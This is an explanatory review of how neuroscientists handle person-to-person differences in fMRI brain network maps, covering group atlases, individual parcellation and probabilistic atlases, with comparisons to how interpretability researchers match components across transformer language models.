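# Individual Brain Variability and Group-Level Maps: Methods for Comparing Brains and AI Models

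## What is mapped in a brain, and what in an AI model?

Human brains share a general layout, but no two have their functions in exactly the same places. The patch of cortex that responds to faces or to speech may lie a centimetre further back in one person than in another, or cover twice the area. Neuroscientists usually scan many people and average the results, but the average is meaningful only to the extent that a given spot does the same job in everyone.

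Researchers have developed four methods to deal with variability between individual brains. A group atlas maps brain regions or networks using many people's scans, aligned to one shared set of coordinates. Individual-specific parcellation draws the borders separately for each person. Hyperalignment rotates each person's response patterns into a common space, where the same stimulus evokes nearly the same pattern across people. Representational similarity analysis compares two brains by which stimuli evoke similar responses in each, without matching their parts.

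Researchers who study the inside of AI models have a related problem. When they find a component with a recognisable function in one trained network, they want to know whether other networks contain it too. Whether neuroscientists' methods can help depends first on what each field measures.

### What an fMRI scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that active neurons use more energy, the vessels near them widen, and oxygen-rich blood flows in. This raises the ratio of oxygen-rich to oxygen-poor haemoglobin, which strengthens the MRI signal. Researchers call this the BOLD signal, for "blood-oxygen-level-dependent". It is slow and faint, peaking about 5 to 6 seconds after a stimulus, settling completely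 only after 25 to 30 seconds, and usually amounting to 1% of the baseline or less.

The unit of measurement is the voxel, a cube of tissue typically about 3 mm on a side. A scanner takes one reading from each voxel in the brain every 2 to 3 seconds. Each voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so even a perfect reading would give only their combined effect.

Researchers collect two main kinds of data this way. In a task study, people in the scanner do something (look at faces, read sentences) in alternation with a control condition, often in blocks of 15 to 30 seconds. Subtracting the control signal from the task signal at each voxel gives a map of where the task made a difference. In a resting-state study people lie still with no task, and the researcher looks at which regions fluctuate together. For regions i and j with signals x_i(t) and x_j(t), the measure is the ordinary correlation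 over time:

r_ij = corr(x_i(t), x_j(t))

Neuroscientists call the correlation between two regions' activity functional connectivity, although two regions can correlate strongly with no direct fibre between them. A functional network is a set of separate regions whose activity rises and falls together. If a researcher divides the cortex into 333 regions, each person's data yield 55,278 correlations, one for each pair of regions.

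Head size and brain folding vary between people, so before scans can be averaged, software warps each one until its anatomy lines up with a template brain. A common template is MNI152, built from the anatomical scans of 152 people. Other software aligns the folds of the cortical surface. Both methods give every location a coordinate that all participants share, but matching anatomy doesn't guarantee that function matches too. *Neurodiversity in the brain*, a study of face-responsive regions in autism, states the assumption behind group analysis that the same voxel does much the same thing in each person. Where it doesn't, the average favours responses that happen to line up across people. The review *Dense Phenotyping of Human Brain Network Organization Using Precision fMRI* (2025) calls the result "the average brain", a construct that obscures what is peculiar to any one person.

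### How people differ

Gordon and Nelson (2021), in *Three types of individual variation in brain networks*, sort individual differences in functional connectivity into differences in connection strength, spatial placement and topology. Both had spent years building group-average regions and distrusted maps of single people because they looked noisy and strange. They changed their minds when they saw data from people whom colleagues had scanned for many hours, because noise could no longer explain the oddities. Much of that data came from the Midnight Scan Club, ten volunteers with ten sessions each.

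Connection strength is a familiar difference between people. The same region, in the same place, correlates more strongly with its partner regions in one person than in another. The difference can be large enough to change which network a region belongs to. Every volunteer had a similarly shaped region at the front of the cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the brain, with strong links to the same deeper structures. In some people this region also belonged to the default network (regions more active at rest than during most tasks), and in others to the salience network.

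Spatial placement covers regions that keep their connections but shift, grow or shrink. The best example comes from Nelson, the first Midnight Scan Club volunteer. One of the four main nodes of the parietal memory network normally sits on the inner face of the brain, but in Nelson it lay about 30 mm away along the surface, on the outer side. Errors in the warping step were around 1 mm, far too small to explain the shift. A neighbouring region had nearly doubled in area and filled the space it left.

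Differences in topology are harder to handle because the brains don't all have the same list of parts. Area 55b, a small area in the frontal lobe, is a single piece in most people and two separate pieces in a minority. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack had himself scanned repeatedly. Group studies always assign a certain spot to the fronto-parietal network, but in his brain it correlated with the cingulo-opercular network, whose nearest usual territory was well away from it. Gordon and Nelson acknowledge that such a spot might be an extreme case of displacement or of altered strength, and that they cannot tell which.

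Each kind of difference can be mistaken for another. If a researcher places a standard region on Nelson's brain and measures its connectivity, the region covers the wrong tissue and its connections appear abnormally weak. Smaller shifts cause a subtler version of this error by mixing signals from two neighbouring regions, and small regions are affected most. Conversely, if a region is in the usual place but has different connections, a network map will show one network as larger and another as smaller, as though their borders had moved.

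In *Two common and distinct forms of variation in human functional brain networks*, Dworetsky, Seitzman and colleagues distinguished two ways a person's networks can deviate from the group map. In border shifts, a network extends past its usual edge. In "ectopic intrusions", islands of a network appear at a distance from its usual territory. They studied 374 unrelated people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of scans, and nine from the Midnight Scan Club. More than 99% of people had at least one deviation of each kind. Islands made up about 43% of all deviations in the larger group, and roughly 30% when only those separated by a gap of 10 mm were counted. A method that corrects only for local displacement will therefore miss a good share of the differences between people.

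Brains still have much in common. Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, compared brain networks from nine people across ten sessions, at rest and in four tasks. They found that features shared by all people accounted for roughly 35–40% of the similarity between measurements, stable features of the individual for about the same share, and the session for around 5%.

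### Noise that looks like a difference

That low figure for sessions depended on a lot of data, since Gratton and colleagues pooled five sessions for each main estimate. In a short scan, measurement noise can imitate all three kinds of difference. Take strength first. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero by a known amount:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_i × reliability_j)

If the true correlation between two regions is 0.6 and the reliability in each is 0.5, the researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.3, and someone with a noisier scan will seem to have weaker connections. Near a border, where two networks fit a voxel almost equally well, a little noise can change which network the voxel is assigned to, so the border appears to move. A noisy patch farther inside a network can look like an island of another network. Some of the error is systematic. Gordon and Nelson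 note that signal quality in deep structures depends on their distance from the scanner's coil, and therefore on head size.

More scanning reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of a bodily state that a person brings to every session. Hill, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological arousal as a predominant source of individual differences*, estimated arousal in 462 people from slow, body-wide swings in blood oxygenation, which shrink as arousal rises. The size of the swings correlated at 0.70 with the connectivity between the default network and the dorsal attention network (active when people attend to their surroundings), which means it accounted for about half of the variance in that connectivity between people. The correlation held in a second session, and also after the researchers removed the swings from the signal. If some people are habitually drowsy in scanners,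 their connectivity will look like a stable trait partly because of that drowsiness. The finding bears on connection strength much more than on layout, because drowsiness seems unlikely to move a node 30 mm round to the other side of the cortex.

### What an interpretability researcher records

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current ones are transformers, stacks of layers with the same internal design. For each token the model carries along a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds its own output to. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does this:

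y = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = y + (output of the feed-forward block)

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights that sum to one to that token and the earlier ones, then brings in the weighted average of their contents. A simple and common type of head puts most of its weight on the previous token. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the resulting value, to the block's output. A "unit" is any single coordinate of this activity, whether a neuron or one of the numbers in the residual stream.

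The arithmetic is therefore completely known, but nobody can tell from it why a model behaves as it does, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. This is partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives the usual account, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A feature here is a direction in the activity that stands for something, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

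To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activity of the first. Given an activity vector x, it computes a long list f of mostly zero values and rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the basic version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_k. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second grows with the total activity in f, so that only a few entries are nonzero for any given x. Each column of W_d is a candidate feature. Researchers disagree about whether this works better than looking at neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. The disagreement matters for comparing models, because researchers can't tell whether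 two models contain the same part until they settle what counts as a part.

Recording a component's activity shows only what that activity correlates with. To test what the component contributes, researchers use ablation, which means setting its output to zero or to its average value and seeing what the model can no longer do.

### Why unit 512 has no counterpart

Suppose a researcher finds that neuron 512 in some layer of one model responds to French text. Neuron 512 in the same layer of a second model, with the same design and the same training data, has no reason to do likewise. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons,

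Σ_k v_k · g(w_k · x + b_k),

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swap neurons 512 and 7, along with their weights, and the model computes exactly what it did before. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, has 3,072 neurons in each such block, so the number of equivalent orderings runs to more than 9,000 digits. Which neuron ends up with which job depends on the random starting weights.

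The same goes for attention heads, whose outputs the layer also adds together. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, concludes from this that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary in the standard transformer. The residual stream's axes are even more arbitrary, since one can rotate them all together, adjust every component that uses the stream to match, and (apart from details of the rescaling steps) leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The practical exception is two models fine-tuned from the same parent, whose units usually still correspond because both models start from the same weights.

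### One case and many

Trott borrows two terms from psychology. Idiographic research characterises a single case, while nomothetic research aims to make claims about a population and studies single cases as samples of it. A surgeon who maps language areas before removing a tumour needs an idiographic result, and so does an auditor deciding whether a particular model is safe to deploy. "Language models contain heads that attend to the previous token" is a nomothetic claim. Trott argues that most interpretability research aims to make such claims, even though its experiments concern one model or a few.

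In AI, the individual case is what Trott calls a model instance, meaning one architecture with one set of starting weights, trained on one dataset. Changing any of the three produces a different instance. Trott's minimum requirement for saying that two instances share a component is that it performs the same function in both. Its position can still vary, as it did for previous-token heads in small models that differed only in their random seed.

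Gordon and Nelson's three kinds of difference apply fairly directly to AI models. An attention head may have a stronger effect in one model than in another, it may be in a different layer, or several heads may share a function that a single head performs in another model. These differences can be confused with one another in models, as they can in brains. If a researcher ablates the head in the expected place and sees no effect, they cannot tell from that alone whether the function is absent, has moved, or is spread over several heads.

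In most other respects the AI researcher has the easier job. Chris Olah, who studies artificial networks, lists the advantages in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Anyone who has a model's weights can record every neuron for as many stimuli as they like, without recording noise, and can see the strength of every connection. Most of the problems described above with short scans and drowsy volunteers do not arise. The researcher can also copy the model, ablate a component in the copy, and restore it afterwards. To learn what a human brain does without a particular region, neuroscientists depend mostly on strokes, injuries and surgery, and the damage seldom matches the region's borders.

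Sampling and anatomical alignment are both harder for AI models than for brains. Humans form a recognisable population, even if researchers sample it badly. AI models exist because companies and laboratories had reasons to build them, and Trott sees no agreed sense in which any set of them is representative. Warping a brain scan to a template usually gets a neuroscientist close to the right place, and even Nelson's displaced node was a recognisable exception. A transformer's layers come in a fixed order, which gives a rough measure of depth, but within a layer there are no spatial neighbourhoods or folds to align.

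## How are group-level maps of the brain made, and what are they good for?

Once many people's brain scans are in one coordinate frame, a researcher can describe each location by its connections, average those descriptions over people, and divide the cortex into regions or networks. *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (Yeo, Krienen and colleagues, 2011) did this with 1,000 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Each person contributed only one or two resting-state scans of about six minutes, which is too little to map one person's brain well. But the average over all of them is very stable, and neuroscientists still use the resulting maps of 7 and 17 networks as a reference.

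### From 1,000 scans to 17 networks

The first step is to align the folds of the cortex. Software reconstructs each person's cortical sheet from an anatomical scan, inflates it into a sphere, and stretches the sphere smoothly to fit the template. The remaining error averages 2–3 mm, or about one voxel, in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and about 6–12 mm in areas 44 and 45, which make up Broca's area. Yeo and colleagues took these figures from earlier studies that identified the areas under a microscope.

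Next comes a connectivity profile for each location. Yeo and colleagues used 18,715 locations across the cortex and 1,175 reference points about 16 mm apart. In each person they correlated the signal at every location with the signal at every reference point, turned the strongest 10% of these correlations into ones, and set the rest to zero. The profile of location v in person n is then a list b_n(v) of 1,175 zeros and ones. Averaging over N people gives

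p(v) = (1/N) Σ_n b_n(v)

where each entry is the share of people in whom v has a strong link to that reference point.

The last step sorts the averaged profiles into K clusters. The algorithm assigns locations to clusters at random, computes a typical profile m_k for each cluster, moves every location to the cluster whose profile it matches best, and repeats. Leaving out the details of the probability model, the assignment rule is

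c(v) = argmax_k corr(p(v), m_k)

Correlation doesn't depend on overall strength, so two locations go in the same cluster if they connect to the same places, even when one has a weaker signal. The rule also doesn't use v's position, so a cluster can consist of separate patches in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes.

The algorithm does not determine K, so Yeo and colleagues chose it by repeatedly splitting the locations into two random halves, clustering one half, and checking how well the result predicted the clustering of the other. Solutions with 7, 10, 12 and 17 networks were more stable than those with slightly more or fewer. They took 7 as a coarse map and 17 as a fine one, and said there may be no single correct number. Later researchers have chosen other numbers. Jingnan Du's abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Not Your Average Brain* symposium describes 15 networks,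 which Du's team derived from 15 people with at least eight scanning sessions each. *Convergent and divergent spatial topographies of individualized brain functional networks* uses 20, and treats the three schemes as agreeing on the main divisions and differing in the finer ones.

To check their maps, Yeo and colleagues built them separately from two groups of 500 people. The two versions gave the same label to 97.4% of locations with 7 networks and to 97.0% with 17. However, both versions are group averages, and they could agree almost perfectly even if neither fitted any individual well.

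Replication also can't catch an error that is present in everyone's scan. The 7-network map puts auditory cortex in the same network as the cortex for touch and movement. The two regions may really be linked, but they also face each other across a deep fold, where 3 mm voxels can blur the signal from one side into the other. Yeo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and more scans at the same resolution would not have helped.

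### Drawing borders directly

Instead of clustering, a researcher can look for borders by computing how quickly some property f changes from one location on the cortical surface to the next, |∇f(v)|, and drawing borders along the ridges where this gradient is steep. *Local-Global Parcellation of the Human Cerebral Cortex from Intrinsic Functional Connectivity MRI* (Schaefer, Kong and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches. Clustering groups locations that behave alike, but it misses some real borders. For example, two earlier clustering atlases did not separate area 4, which controls movement, from area 3, which receives touch, although boundary detection finds the border between them. Boundary detection also more closely resembles how anatomists look for changes in tissue under the microscope.

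Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016), in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, looked for borders in several properties at once. They averaged maps from 210 people in the Human Connectome Project, covering cortical thickness, myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), responses to seven tasks, and resting-state connectivity. They matched the folds gently and then aligned people by their myelin and network maps, rather than by folds alone, because folds are a poor guide to function in much of the cortex. In earlier work, forcing the folds to match more tightly had slightly worsened the alignment of task responses.

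An algorithm marked the steep gradients, and two neuroanatomists decided which ones to accept as borders. They normally required a steep gradient in at least two independent kinds of map, in roughly the same position in both hemispheres. This produced 180 areas per hemisphere, 83 that earlier researchers had described and 97 new ones. In a second group of 210 people, 96% of the borders separated tissue that differed strongly (an effect size above 1) in at least two kinds of map. Glasser and colleagues consider 180 a lower bound, since some of the areas probably contain several smaller ones that their scans could not separate.

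Area 55b, a small frontal area, was hard to align across people because its layout varies. It stands out clearly in the group average. It has little myelin, lies between two better-myelinated areas that help control eye movements, and responds strongly when people listen to stories. In the left hemisphere, 89% of the 210 people had this arrangement. In nine people (4%) the area sat higher up, and in 12 (6%) the two eye-movement areas had merged in the middle and split it in two. Smooth stretching can't correct for these differences, because it can move or resize an area but can't divide one or swap it with a neighbour.

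To avoid forcing these people into the group map, Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier, a small neural network, to recognise each area from 112 measurements at every point on the surface. For a new person, the classifier gives each point a probability of belonging to the area, searching up to 30 mm beyond the area's place on the group map. The parietal node in Nelson's brain, which had moved by about that much, would have been near the limit. When training the classifier on an area, the researchers left out anyone whose version of it seemed out of place, because the group map would have given the wrong labels for that person.

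In the second group of 210 people, the classifier detected 96.6% of all areas. It also correctly found area 55b in the shifted and split examples that the neuroanatomists checked by eye. This standard for detection was loose, because an area counted if its size was between a third and three times that of the group version. In a stricter test, 27 people went through the whole set of scans twice. The overlap between a person's two maps was typically 0.72, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.96 between the group maps from the two sets of 210 people.

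Schaefer and colleagues combined clustering with boundary detection. They used 1,489 young adults with the same kind of six-minute scans as Yeo's, and looked for the labelling of the cortex with the lowest total cost. In outline,

cost = Σ_v D(v) + Σ_uv w(g_uv) δ_uv + λ Σ_v R(v)

D(v) measures how much the signal at v differs from the signal in the rest of its parcel, which is Schaefer and colleagues' term for a region. The second sum runs over neighbouring locations u and v, and δ_uv is 1 if they have different labels and 0 otherwise. Each border adds a penalty w, which shrinks exponentially towards zero as the gradient g_uv rises, so the penalty is small where connectivity changes abruptly. R(v) grows with the distance from v to the centre of its parcel and keeps the parcel in one piece. This last term alone would make parcels unnaturally round, so the procedure starts with a large λ and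 lowers it, reaching zero for almost all parcels.

Schaefer and colleagues published versions with 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 parcels. Schaefer and Yeo now distribute the atlas in ten sizes, starting at 100 parcels, with the parcels matched to Yeo's networks. Compared with other fully automatic atlases with the same number of parcels, the Schaefer atlas had a more uniform signal within each parcel, and its borders agreed about as well with those seen under a microscope. Some parcels cover only part of a cortical area, dividing it by body part. This is useful if, for example, a task involves pressing a button and the researcher wants to separate the hand from the tongue.

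### Counting people instead of averaging signals

A single-label atlas has no record of how many people each label fits. Yeo and colleagues did publish a confidence value for every location, but it measures how much better the averaged profile matches its own network than the next best one. A probabilistic atlas reverses the order of work. The researcher maps each person first and then counts:

P_k(v) = (number of people in whom v belongs to network k) / N

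Taking the most common label at each location turns these counts back into an ordinary map, which may not differ much from an averaged one. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* found that a map of the most common labels in 37 people closely resembled one made by averaging the connectivity of ten others. The advantage of counting is that it also gives the proportion of people who have each label at each location.

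Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, made such an atlas for language from scans of 806 people. Participants read or heard sentences and, as a control, material such as strings of nonwords or degraded speech. For each person, the researchers selected the 10% of voxels in the brain that responded most strongly to sentences relative to the control, then calculated the share of people in whom each voxel was selected. The highest share was 82% in the left hemisphere and 64% in the right, so even the most consistent voxel was not selected in 18% of people. Aligning the brains by their folded surfaces instead of by whole volume raised the peaks to 90% and 80%, so imperfect alignment accounts for part of the mismatch between people.

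The 10% rule gives everyone a language network of the same size. This removes differences in overall signal strength, which may mostly reflect how alert someone was, but it also removes any real differences in size. Lipkin and colleagues therefore released other versions of the map that use a fixed statistical threshold, which have a very similar layout.

The measured response of the language regions also depended on how the regions were defined. Regions located separately in each person showed the largest difference between sentences and the control condition. Group regions from the language atlas showed a smaller difference, and Glasser's areas showed the smallest, with an especially large shortfall in the frontal lobe. The atlas built for language was better at finding language responses than Glasser's general-purpose map, but neither could replace testing each person.

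Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*, applied the same idea to the full set of networks. Their Masonic Institute for the Developing Brain (MIDB) Precision Brain Atlas contains 53,273 individual maps from more than 9,900 people, many of them mapped by several methods. Most of these people are 9- and 10-year-olds from a long-running American study of adolescent development. The main analyses used two matched groups of about 3,000 children, all with at least ten minutes of data nearly free of head movement. The two groups' probability maps for the frontoparietal network correlated at 0.9996.

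Hermosillo and colleagues then tested whether studies of brain and behaviour would be more reproducible if they left out the parts of the brain where people's networks differ. They kept only locations that belonged to the same network in at least 75% of the children, which left 80 regions, and compared these with a widely used group atlas of 333 regions. Across children, they correlated the strength of each connection between two regions with scores for general ability, executive function (roughly, planning and self-control), and learning and memory. They did this in random subsets of one group and checked how well the pattern of correlations matched the pattern in the whole of the other group.

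With the 80 high-agreement regions, it took 30 to 46% fewer children to match the reproducibility that the 333-region atlas achieved with 1,250: 873 for general ability, 702 for executive function and 675 for learning and memory. Having fewer regions doesn't explain this, because 80 regions drawn at random from the 333 did about as well as the full set. A plausible explanation is that in low-agreement locations the "same" connection links different networks in different children, so pooling their data weakens any relationship with behaviour.

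Hermosillo and colleagues also tried a set of regions where several networks overlap. For executive function, these gave even more reproducible maps, so agreement on a single network can't be the only thing that affects reproducibility. A more reproducible map also doesn't necessarily predict behaviour better. The researchers warn that the locations they left out, many in the lateral prefrontal cortex, may carry information needed for prediction.

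### Uses of a group map

The simplest benefit of a group-level map is a common set of names. Glasser and colleagues point out that neuroscientists often couldn't tell whether two studies had found the same area, because they reported coordinates and looked them up on a map that Korbinian Brodmann drew by hand in 1909. With an atlas, they can report a response in area 55b and others will know where to look. Names for networks are less settled. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* had to treat Yeo's "control C" as its parietal memory network and Yeo's "temporal parietal" as its language network to compare the two sets of maps.

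Group maps also make the data manageable. The Human Connectome Project's standard format has 91,282 locations per brain, which gives about 4.2 billion pairs to correlate. Grouping the locations into 500 regions reduces that to about 125,000 pairs. Averaging the signal within a region also reduces noise, and unlike ordinary smoothing it doesn't mix signals across a border, provided the border is in the right place for that person.

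When a scan is too short to map a person's brain on its own, a group map can serve as a starting estimate, which the person's own data then adjust. Hughes, Krendl and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized mapping of functional brain networks in older adulthood*, used this approach with 10 to 15 minutes of resting-state data per person. Nettekoven, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping*, found that combining their group atlas with a short individual scan markedly improved predictions of the borders between a person's functional regions. The quality of the starting estimate depends on what the atlas participants did in the scanner. A dataset of body movements alone gave Nettekoven and colleagues a clear motor map but fragmented the cognitive regions, while one on working memory and executive control had the opposite weakness.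 They therefore pooled seven task datasets.

A group map can also guide the search for a region in an individual brain. Lipkin and colleagues used the overlap map of 220 of their participants to draw six generous outlines in the left hemisphere, then mirrored them onto the right. Within each outline, a researcher picks the 10% of voxels that respond most strongly to language in the person being studied, so the outlines only have to be roughly right. The outlines also let researchers match language regions between people, which they couldn't do from response strength alone.

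Where people vary little, the group map may be enough on its own. V1 is the clearest case, because its position follows the folds closely. In other parts of the cortex, a probabilistic atlas at least shows where people agree most. *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect*, for example, used only 27 high-agreement regions. Hermosillo and colleagues suggest that doctors could use the probabilities to aim magnetic brain stimulation when they have no scan of the patient. One such treatment, for depression, targets a prefrontal spot whose activity falls when that of the subgenual cortex, deep in the frontal lobe, rises. In a demonstration with ten people, a spot with a 75% probability of belonging to the frontoparietal network showed this relationship in most of them, while a nearby spot with a 35% probability showed it inconsistently.

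All of these uses assume that the new person resembles the people in the atlas. Yeo, Glasser and Schaefer all worked with healthy adults no older than 35. Hughes and colleagues found that the layout of networks varies more from person to person in older adults than in younger ones. They also cite earlier evidence that even an atlas made only from older people fits an older person less well than an atlas made from young adults fits a young adult.

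## What does averaging across brains hide, and what does it invent?

In a hypothetical example, a strip of cortex has four segments. Three people each have function A in one segment and function B in the next, but the pair starts in a different segment in each person.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | – | – |
| Person 2 | – | A | B | – |
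| Person 3 | – | – | A | B |
| Average | ⅓ A | ⅓ A, ⅓ B | ⅓ A, ⅓ B | ⅓ B |

In the average, segments 2 and 3 appear to serve both functions, though each segment serves only one in any given person. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might report a multipurpose zone in the middle of the strip, or a gradual change from A to B, but none of the three people has either. All three have a sharp border between A and B, which is missing from the average.

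Choosing the most common label at each location causes a different error. Suppose that at every point in some region, 40% of people have network X, and the other 60% divide evenly among three other networks. The group map then labels the whole region X, though X fills only 40% of it in the average person. A probabilistic atlas avoids this exaggeration because it keeps P_k(v), the proportion of people with network k at location v, for every network instead of only the most common label. Averaging P_k(v) over the region gives network k's mean share of its area.

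### Prefrontal cortex in ten people

Both errors seem to affect maps of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the outer side of the front of the brain that is important for planning and reasoning. Group studies tend to describe it as a broad multipurpose zone or a set of smooth gradients, whereas researchers who record from neurons or trace fibres find neighbouring areas with different preferences. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, Zach Ladwig and colleagues suspected that averaging explained the discrepancy. They scanned ten people aged 18 to 33, each for about two hours at rest and six hours of tasks. From the resting data, they mapped each person's networks and compared them with a group map based on the most common network labels in 37 other people.

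The frontoparietal network, which is active in many demanding tasks, took up 36% of the lateral prefrontal cortex in the group map but only 25% on average in individuals. The group map also showed one large continuous region of this network, which only one of the ten people had. In the others, the network was often in several pieces. Two default networks and a visual network were larger in individuals than in the group map. The study's 2025 preprint concluded that averaging can produce features that reflect no individual participant. The large frontoparietal region describes nine of the ten people poorly, but it isn't quite an example of this, since one person did have it.

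Ladwig and colleagues also counted how many different association networks (those not devoted to the senses or movement) lay within 6 to 14 mm of each location. They found 3.36 on average in individuals and 2.53 in the group map, so a person's prefrontal cortex has more networks close together than the group map shows.

Some of this fine structure was common to nearly everyone. Towards the front of the region, the group map shows a patch of the cingulo-opercular network, which helps to maintain control during a task. All ten people had a small piece of the dorsal attention network next to this patch, and nine also had a small piece of the language network next to it. The group map shows neither piece, probably because they are small and their exact positions vary from person to person. One person had a second cingulo-opercular patch with the two neighbouring pieces in reverse order.

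Other features appeared in only a few people. In four of the ten, pieces of the language network lay inside territory that the group map assigns to the frontoparietal network. These pieces responded to language but not to a spatial memory task, and the frontoparietal tissue beside them did the opposite. Regions of the same size and location in the other six people showed no preference for language. Averaging all ten people would make these spots appear to respond a little to both language and spatial memory, like segments 2 and 3 of the strip.

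In the task data, prefrontal activity maps differed more between people than between demanding tasks. Maps from two people doing the same task correlated at 0.27 on average, while maps from one person doing eight different tasks correlated at 0.58.

### Could the fragments be noise?

A group map will look smoother than an individual one even if all brains are alike, because averaging removes noise. Noise can also create false islands, as it does in short scans, and can make the largest network look smaller by relabelling parts of it. So a sceptic could accept all the numbers above and still prefer the group map.

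To test this, Ladwig and colleagues collected extra data from two participants, split each person's sessions into two halves, and mapped the halves separately. The overlap between two maps of the same person was 0.79, compared with 0.34 between maps of different people. Task activity maps correlated at 0.85 within a person and 0.39 between people. Random noise wouldn't put the same fragments in the same places twice. The test included only two people, but it was fairly strict because each half contained only about 75 minutes of usable data, while every full map in the study used at least 100 minutes.

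An artefact could also repeat from session to session, for example if the signal is always weak in one part of the brain. The preprint reports that signal quality was almost unrelated to how many networks lay close together (r = 0.02). The researchers also removed patches smaller than 50 mm² so they didn't inflate the count.

The task data are perhaps the best evidence that individual network borders are real, because they came from separate scans. Activity during language, social reasoning, and remembering or imagining events followed a person's own borders more closely than the group's or another person's. If the borders were noise, they would not predict where activity appears during a story. The advantage of individual maps held across the cortex but was largest in the lateral prefrontal region, so averaging works unusually poorly there.

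Finally, Ladwig and colleagues repeated the network analysis on six people from a public dataset, scanned with a stronger magnet and smaller voxels. The frontoparietal network took up 23.9% of the region in these individuals and 35.5% in the group map, and five of the six had the three-network arrangement. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for the main findings. It may still explain some individual patches, since an overlap of 0.79 leaves room for errors. A sample of ten is also too small to establish how common each variant is.

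### Broca's area and the default network

In 1861 Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the area named after him is specialised for language or does more general work, such as holding information in memory. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found that the area contains some regions specialised for language and others that do more general work.

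Forty people read sentences and lists of nonwords, and after each one judged whether a given word or nonword had appeared in it. Because the nonword version is harder, Fedorenko and colleagues treated voxels that responded more to nonwords as candidates for general mental effort, and voxels that responded more to sentences as candidates for language. They then tested both sets with arithmetic, memory tasks, and tasks that require people to suppress an obvious response. Each task had an easy and a hard version, and 13 to 16 people did each task. To avoid circularity, they measured the responses to sentences and nonwords in a scanning run they hadn't used to choose the voxels.

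Language regions and general-purpose regions each appeared in at least 90% of people, and the two lay side by side. In area 45, the front part of Broca's area, harder arithmetic raised the signal by 0.49 percentage points in the general-purpose region and not at all in the language region. The two were less clearly separated in area 44, where the language region also responded to a harder verbal memory task and to one of the suppression tasks. In each person, the language region appeared to have general-purpose cortex in front of it and behind it. Because the language region's exact position varies from person to person, an average can easily suggest a single area that does both jobs. *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially* replicates the result and links each region to a wider network.

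*Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain* objects to how Fedorenko and colleagues identify the language system. It argues that subtracting responses to nonwords from responses to sentences is a procedure, not a definition of what is specific to language, and that even simple tasks like this one also engage general-purpose regions. This is a fair objection to the label "language-selective", but it weakens the claim that two neighbouring regions behave differently less, because that claim rests on their responses to the other six tasks.

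The default network is a larger example, because the average merges two networks across much of the brain. Braga and Buckner (2017), in *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, scanned four young women 24 times each. They explored half the sessions and kept the other half for testing. In the exploratory half, they noticed that two neighbouring points in the left prefrontal cortex belonged to different networks. Both networks resembled the default network and ran alongside each other through the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, but only one correlated with the parahippocampal cortex, a memory-related region next to the hippocampus.

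For the test, they took the two prefrontal points, a and b, and a pair of points, a′ and b′, from the matching networks in another part of the brain. If the networks are really separate, then

[r(a, a′) − r(a, b′)] − [r(b, a′) − r(b, b′)] > 0

where r is the correlation between two points' signals. Testing five parts of the brain in four people gave 20 comparisons, and all 20 were significant in the unused sessions. When Braga and Buckner applied one person's points to another person's data, the separation largely vanished. This is why a group average has trouble finding it: the two networks are so close together that a point in one person's first network may fall in another person's second.

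Two of the four women had noticeably blurrier maps, for reasons Braga and Buckner couldn't identify, but the split in the default network was clear in all four. *Parallel distributed networks resolved at high resolution reveal close juxtaposition* reports both networks in all five of its participants.

Merging neighbouring brain areas in a group map can have medical consequences. In *Precision Neuroimaging for Localization-Related Psychiatry*, Laumann, Zorumski and Dosenbach (2023) describe two adjacent spots low on the inner face of the frontal lobe. The group map places both in the default network, but in the person they show, one belongs to the salience network. A doctor who uses the group map to aim brain stimulation could therefore stimulate the wrong network. Laumann and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why such treatments work inconsistently, though they acknowledge that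 no large randomised trial had yet compared individual targets with standard ones.

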